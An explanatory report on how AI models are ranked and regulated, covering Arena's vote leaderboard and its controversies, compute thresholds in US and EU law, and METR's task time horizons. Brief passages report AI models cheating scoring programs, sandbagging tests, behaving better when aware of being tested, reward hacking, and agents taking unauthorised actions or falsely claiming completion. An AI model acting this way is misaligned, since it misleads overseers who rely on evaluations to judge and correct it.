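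Journalists treated the ranking as a league table. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says the ranking influences funding, launches and publicity. In China, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists the new entries, climbers and fallers every week, though it adds that the scores reflect subjective preference and are not an absolute test of ability.

Polymarket and Kalshi, two sites where people bet on future events, have also used the Arena's text ranking to settle contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. The title of Polymarket's contract for August 2025 referred to the "best" model and didn't mention votes or style. Its terms specified the ranking with style control switched off, although the Arena's site by then showed it switched on by default. OpenAI's new GPT-5 led the default ranking that month and Google's Gemini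 2.5 Pro led the one in the contract, so the style control setting determined which bets paid out.

### Meta's special entry

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place on the leaderboard. Users who downloaded it were confused because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report from later that month, gives the likely reason. The version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality", and the public could not download it.

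The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could see what voters had liked. According to the data-labelling company Surge AI, the special version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold type and emoji but did not give the time. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. They changed their rules and added the version that Meta had actually released, which ranked about 32nd.

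Both versions came from the same company and the same model family, so the difference of about thirty places between them is a rough measure of how far tuning for voters can move a model. Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a worse result than Chiang and colleagues got. Surge AI sells paid human judgements as an alternative to volunteers' votes, so it had a reason to look for bad ones. The evidence from Maverick does not depend on Surge AI's figure.

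### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks after the Llama release, Singh and colleagues published their audit. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began to investigate after noticing that the site rarely showed one of these models to voters. The others came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The team combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025.

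The most-quoted finding by Singh and colleagues was that Meta had tested 27 unreleased model versions on the site before Llama 4 came out. Google had tested ten between January and March. Companies could see how each version did, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing this and inferred that the site had told only some companies about this option.

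Testing many versions can help a company through luck, as with Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet, or by letting it pick a version that voters actually prefer. In the argument that followed, people often confused the two.

Luck is a modest problem. The original audit simulated a gain of 100 points or more. The operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this simulation left out the Bradley–Terry model and that the result depended entirely on how much variation its designers had assumed. The revised audit gives about 50 points for 20 model versions, although one of its summaries still has the old figure of 100 points for ten. The operators' own simulation, with identical models, gives 11 points for the best of 50 after 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores will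 be about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that this bonus fades as the released model collects new votes.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The operators replied that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlapped. They were right that the scores were statistically the same, but a company that published only the higher one would still have gained four places.

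A more serious problem is selection, where a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. LMArena does not regard this as a fault, because it thinks a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That defence works if the best model is also the one Arena visitors like most, but Llama 4 had just shown that the two could be very different. Willison made the simpler complaint that LMArena's first reply did not address companies' ability to hide their failures, even though those failures would have told the public something useful about how the companies build models.

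The operators disputed that the rules were secret, pointing to a policy that LMSYS (2024) had published more than a year earlier. They said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had helped Cohere itself test nine. They also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions at once, which suggests that the old policy was not very clear. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its scores would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

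A second dispute, over data, was partly a matter of definitions. The operators said the audit put open models' share of contests at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The smaller number, which the audit gives as 8.9%, covers only models whose makers publish everything, including code and data. The audit counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure. Neither side disputes that big companies got more data. The audit estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. On some days, one of their models took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The operators say they show the best models more often because visitors like to see them.

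More contests produce more examples of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a small model on different amounts of it and evaluating them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against a Meta model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a broad examination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
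| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The operators fairly object that an AI model judged ArenaHard, so the experiment can't show for certain that the 112% gain would hold for human votes. Still, rankings on ArenaHard and the Arena usually agree closely, and the results in the last column are hard to dismiss. The training more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-style requests but did not improve its examination results.

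### Two votes out of 57,000

Even if the rules are fair, the top models' scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the order. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the scores, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores. In one public set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed the leader. On MT-Bench, a smaller collection of expert judgements on prepared questions, changing the leader took removing about 3% of the votes.

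Removing two votes changed the leader because the method searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and the top two models in the data set, both versions of GPT-4, had nearly equal scores. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. A few votes can change the winner of any close election in the same way. The result is a good reason to ignore first place when the margin is tiny, but it does not show that the ranking as a whole is fragile.

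The operators publish margins of error, and they used to give the same rank to models whose margins overlapped. Arena's current method gives each model a unique rank and a *rank spread*, the best and worst places it could plausibly hold. In the table for the first week of September 2026, which IT之家 reprinted, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, although these scores are too close to separate the two models clearly.

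### A company with customers

The students' project became a business in April 2025 and raised $100 million a month later at a valuation of about $600 million. Originally called Chatbot Arena, it was renamed LMArena and then Arena. Reuters reported in January 2026 that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The investment firm Felicis and the University of California, where the project began, led that round (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

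Voting is still free. The money comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells detailed analyses of the votes to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, eight months after its launch. Customers pay for what they use, so the chief executive does not describe this income as recurring.

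When the company announced the October round, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, according to IT之家. That role is awkward for the company because developers on the leaderboard are also its customers. In speech recognition, the sponsor had a government bureau prepare the tests. Arena publishes its scoring code and some of its votes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* invites outsiders to use them to audit the ranking. Outsiders can check the arithmetic this way, but they need the rest of the data to check which models the site shows and how often.

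### Which company leads

In the autumn of 2026, first place in Arena's text ranking changed hands twice in about a month. According to 杨 (2026), *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 27 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed Argon on 29 October. By late November, Google held the top three places. Arena also ranks models as *agents*, programs that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and the order was quite different in that ranking.

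| Model | Text rank | Text score | Expected share of votes against the leader | Agent rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 | – | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 | 49% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1513 | 48% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1503 | 47% | 1 |

That week, one headline could have correctly said that Google led and another that Anthropic led, both citing the same website. The text scores were also so close that Carbon should have beaten Argon in only 51% of votes, and it would take about 10,000 direct contests between them to distinguish that from an even split. Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, was 22nd but only 39 points below Carbon, so it should have won about 44% of votes against it.

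Over longer periods, the differences in score are large enough to be meaningful. GPT-4 Turbo led in December 2023 with 1217. Carbon's score of 1527 implies that it would win 86% of votes against GPT-4 Turbo. The exact figure is unreliable because the requests, the judges and the default treatment of style have all changed since then, but anyone who has used both models would expect Carbon to win.

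Other tests support the same distinction between large and small gaps. In 2024 LiveBench, a collection of questions with checkable answers, reported a correlation of about 0.9 between its scores and the Arena's. Weak models do badly on both, but even with a correlation that high across dozens of models, the order of the top five, which companies advertise, can easily differ between the two.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical requests. This fits the results on length and factual errors and fairly describes Meta's special entry, but it is too strong as a general account. Graduate students who checked the facts mostly agreed with the public, and GPT-4's huge lead in programming did not come from persuasive wording. The paper's other point, that short conversations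 reveal little about long and consequential work, is better supported, because the agent ranking was so different.

Arena has been moving towards such work. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* describe a new version of the agent ranking from 18 November 2026, with six separate indexes. In October the company introduced an Alignment Index. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it counts how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. A visitor comparing two pleasant answers would easily miss these failures.

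In July 2026 Arena also introduced AutoEvals, which rank models without new votes. They use *reward models*, programs trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer a person would prefer. They are fast, and a company can use them on its own private requests. Unless someone corrects for it, they will also favour long answers, as the voters did, and they will continue to reflect past voters' standards even if the public has since become more demanding.

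## Training compute as a legal threshold

An Arena score exists only after a company has finished a model and thousands of people have tried it. Lawmakers who wanted to place duties on the makers of the most powerful models needed a number developers could know in advance. They chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers had counted operations to plan budgets and draw scaling curves, but nobody had designed the count as a test of what a model can do.

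### Counting the operations

For each token of training text, a language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³, or almost exactly 10²⁶. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts only these *active* parameters.

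Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so at 40% of full speed the developer would need about 25,000 to finish in the same time.

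Neither method specifies which computation counts as training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, found no agreed standard and noted that estimates usually covered only the final run of *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that run, because later stages typically added about 1% more compute. The EU's AI Act uses the cumulative total, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The choice matters more now that companies use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if both stages count.

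### Two round numbers

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The order gave no reason for either number. Both applied only until the secretary of commerce set other conditions, which the secretary was to "update as needed on a regular basis". In July 2023, a white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, had given 10²⁶ as an example of a possible threshold.

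Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if, among other possibilities, its capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". That is hard to check, so under Article 51 a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In December 2023 the Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well.

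The American threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was set above every known model, while the European one, a tenth as high, was set at the level of the best models. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold as of July 2024. The tenfold gap was smaller than it looks, because the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it increases tenfold in 20 months.

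President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but other lawmakers had already adopted its threshold. California's legislature used 10²⁶ in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model using the same threshold and wording as the revoked order. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes.

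| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Duties began August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect January 2027 |

The compute threshold began as a stopgap in an order that is no longer in force, and within two years it had become state law. Copying it was convenient because companies and their lawyers already knew the number and had raised most of their objections.

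### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are related only indirectly. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8, for example, and compute and risk were related in no other way, the correlation between them would be only about 0.5.

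Supporters of compute thresholds point to their practical advantages. A developer has to plan a large training run in detail, so it knows the approximate compute before it starts and can secure the model from the first day. The calculation costs almost nothing. A cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm the amount without seeing the developer's code or data. Training costs also rise with compute. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level leaves out students and most start-ups.

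Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to its risks than training compute is, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and experts disagree about which tests are adequate. A company could also train its model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability being tested. If the company instead cut training compute to stay under a legal threshold, without changing its methods, its product would be worse.

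Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold only to identify which models deserve a closer look, and then use tests to determine what the developer has to do. EU law already uses a threshold this way for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it creates, even though smaller platforms can also cause harm.

Such a filter works only if it catches the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that it would, because frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute".

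### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, disputed that premise in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a smaller or larger number. The Commission's explanation partly answers this objection, since it gives a reason for putting the threshold at the frontier of 2023, but it offers no evidence that danger begins there.

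Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Falcon is about 22 times larger, but the laws set their thresholds in operations, and Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens to Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The formula therefore gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. This roughly fivefold difference is still large for two models released seven months apart.

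Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data and better training methods. Developers can also let a model work longer on each question after training, which improves its ability without adding training compute. Hooker expects companies to exploit vague rules about what to count, and cites Goodhart's law. Some known harms, such as repeating private information from training data, also occur in models far below either threshold.

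Heim and Koessler accept that last point and would cover such harms with rules for all models. Their real disagreement with Hooker is about speed. They expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and doubted that training after the pretraining stage would let a model "skip multiple generations" of compute growth. Hooker thought the relationship was already changing too fast for any fixed number. (Cohere turned her essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. As a developer, it had a stake in which models the rules covered.)

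### Claude below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported on 4 December that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he also wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

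This is compatible with the 2020 curves, which describe the effect of more compute when training methods stay the same, but those methods have changed quickly. The law-journal article cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain higher, at about sixfold a year. Over the three years since the executive order, each operation would have become 16 times as effective at the first rate and 216 times as effective at the second. To catch the same abilities as 10²⁶ did in 2023, a threshold would now need to be about 6 × 10²⁴ by the first estimate, or 5 × 10²³ by the second.

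The threshold can therefore cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ operations. By that estimate, a 10²⁶ threshold covers Grok 3 but not some much stronger models from 2026.

Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov observes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If so, the threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but not the tier below. According to the post, the figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving that stage out of the count.

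Building such models is still expensive despite these figures. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies use enormous amounts of it on experiments and on generating training data. The legal thresholds mostly measure the compute used in the final training run, not in the years of experiments that may precede it.

The disclosure also weakens one practical argument for compute, that it is easy to calculate. It is easy only for people who have the developer's records. Cloud providers could in principle verify a developer's figures, but without such checks, outside experts had been overestimating Claude's compute.

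IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the recommendation more credible, although it also advertises the company's efficiency.

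### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan was mainly answering a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In November Pachocki had published the company's pretraining losses and suggested that laboratories agree not to go below a given loss until each could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss at least reflects better algorithms, which compute does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

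Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued against using loss alone as a limit. He first objected that a laboratory measures pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. 机器之心 reports the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
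| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The figures also count against Heim and Koessler's forecast, because OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model at release, and o1 had already overtaken it through further training. The relation between loss and capability also seems unsteady over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but 机器之心 says that the capability index did not speed up to match.

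The second objection is a version of Goodhart's law in which developers try to make their models look worse. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer could adjust the end of pretraining to raise the measured loss, then recover the lost ability later. Making the finished model look weak would be harder, because the developer has to sell it.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to earn it by improper means. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls the result preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because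 it suspected a test.

Kaplan proposes several measures instead of a single limit. Loss would remain as an early warning. Laboratories would add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans are still involved. Independent evaluators with the same access as employees would examine models before release. These measures would probably track danger much better than compute does, but they would lose most of what Heim and Koessler valued, because a regulator could not work out the results before training and would need the laboratory's cooperation to get them.

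### Moving the threshold

The laws differ in how easily their compute thresholds can be changed. Article 51 of the EU Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler suspect that the hardware reason rests on a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips change who can afford 10²⁵ operations but not what a model trained with that many operations can do. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

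It is also unclear whether the threshold should fall because algorithms are improving or rise because large models are becoming more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 developers would have trained 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. On that forecast, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would roughly double the number of models that regulators have to supervise, and many of those models might be ordinary by then.

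Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. Heim and Koessler discuss one that stays at a tenth of the largest model's training compute. Either would remove the need to keep amending a number, but if models are still ranked by compute, a highly capable model could stay below the threshold because it was trained efficiently. Hooker would therefore rank models by an index of several measures.

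Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk based on other factors, including its capabilities, the quality of its training data and its number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no such risk. California's definition of a frontier model uses only a compute threshold.

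## Task time horizons and capability indexes

A model's training compute does not measure what the model can do, so since 2025 researchers have used two kinds of measure that do. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A *capability index* combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Researchers designed both to produce trend lines, whereas in 1994 Stephen Coles had to draw his from existing chess ratings.

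### Timing people, then testing machines

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) argued that benchmarks were saturating too fast for any single one to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with the models of 2025. A benchmark score also means little to an outsider, whereas nearly everyone has some idea of what a person can do in an hour.

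The team began with 170 tasks whose answers a computer can mark. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 ranged from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were research engineering problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

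The team then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

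Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running code, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

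Chess federations use the same curve, with an opponent in place of the task. A federation estimates an opponent's strength from game results, but METR set each task's difficulty by timing how long people took to complete it, so it can report results in minutes instead of rating points.

### Fifty per cent and eighty per cent

Suppose a model completes 91% of four-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. A curve with h at 60 minutes and β at 0.6 passes through all three points, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, so halving one hour 2.3 times gives the 80% horizon, about 12 minutes.

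Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A headline writer might say the model in the example can do "one-hour tasks", but it would still fail nearly a quarter of tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

Horizons at higher success rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a curve in which a model has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. The logistic curve in the example gives 12 minutes at 80% and 18 seconds at 99%. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't calculate the horizon from the published 50% figure alone.

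METR answers this and other common objections in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its results page. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to grow similarly.

According to the same page, a 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

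### A line that doubles

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Plotted against release date on a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line and double every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizons double every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's position, because a batch of easy tasks raises every model's horizon at once. They also noticed that o3 was well above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024.

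METR (2026) revised the measure in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it accepted a slight change in what the chart measures to get a better set.

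Two months later, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first four rows below come from the January revision, so they do not include this correction.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
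| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, made a strong impression because it was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader of two months before. Understanding AI, which reports the error range, notes that METR's own staff urged people not to take the number too seriously. The range runs from below GPT-5.2's estimate to more than ten times it. (Errors in the tasks affect both models alike, so Opus 4.6 was more likely to be the better model than the range alone suggests.)

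### Whose hour?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The contractors' times predicted the models' success well, but the models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If all the task lengths had been based on maintainers' times, a two-hour horizon might have been 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this, and its results page advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project.

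The calculation also bases a task's length only on the people who completed it. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people timed were systematically faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

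That supports METR's greater trust in the slope, with one exception that ErnestScribbler could not test. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. The longest tasks would then look shorter, relative to the easy ones, than they really are, and the line would be too flat.

Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can score all of them, whereas ordinary work is messier. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model is working. The models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR has since found that horizons also grow exponentially in other fields, though their lengths vary widely, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On another set of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified, the horizon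 doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. Part of that gap probably arose because SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long an engineer who knew the code would take, and their estimates were too low for the easiest problems.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time humans take. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. This is roughly true over most of the range, but tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains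 and look equally big on the chart.

Binet's years of mental age had the same problem, because they may not be equal steps. Unlike Binet, METR published data that let others check this. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicts success on held-out tasks better than METR's, and it substantially changes the horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

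Their method also gives each model an ability score that has no unit of time. Oddly, when these scores were rescaled to fit METR's scale, they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general skill at these tasks very well and time horizons in minutes slightly less well.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

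A time horizon is hard to estimate for a model that completes nearly every task, because there are too few failures to fit the curve. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just reached that level, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In January METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. By February, METR (2026) had already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

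Long tasks take a lot of labor to create and to time. Ten successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take ten working weeks, plus the time of those who failed or gave up. Stronger models also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR's reviewers look for such attempts and rescore them, but in June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR said it could not give a robust figure for that model.

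On 20 November 2026, METR published a new chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that such capabilities have become harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At the rate in the 2025 paper, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would have grown to about 13 hours by November 2026, about a third of a working week.

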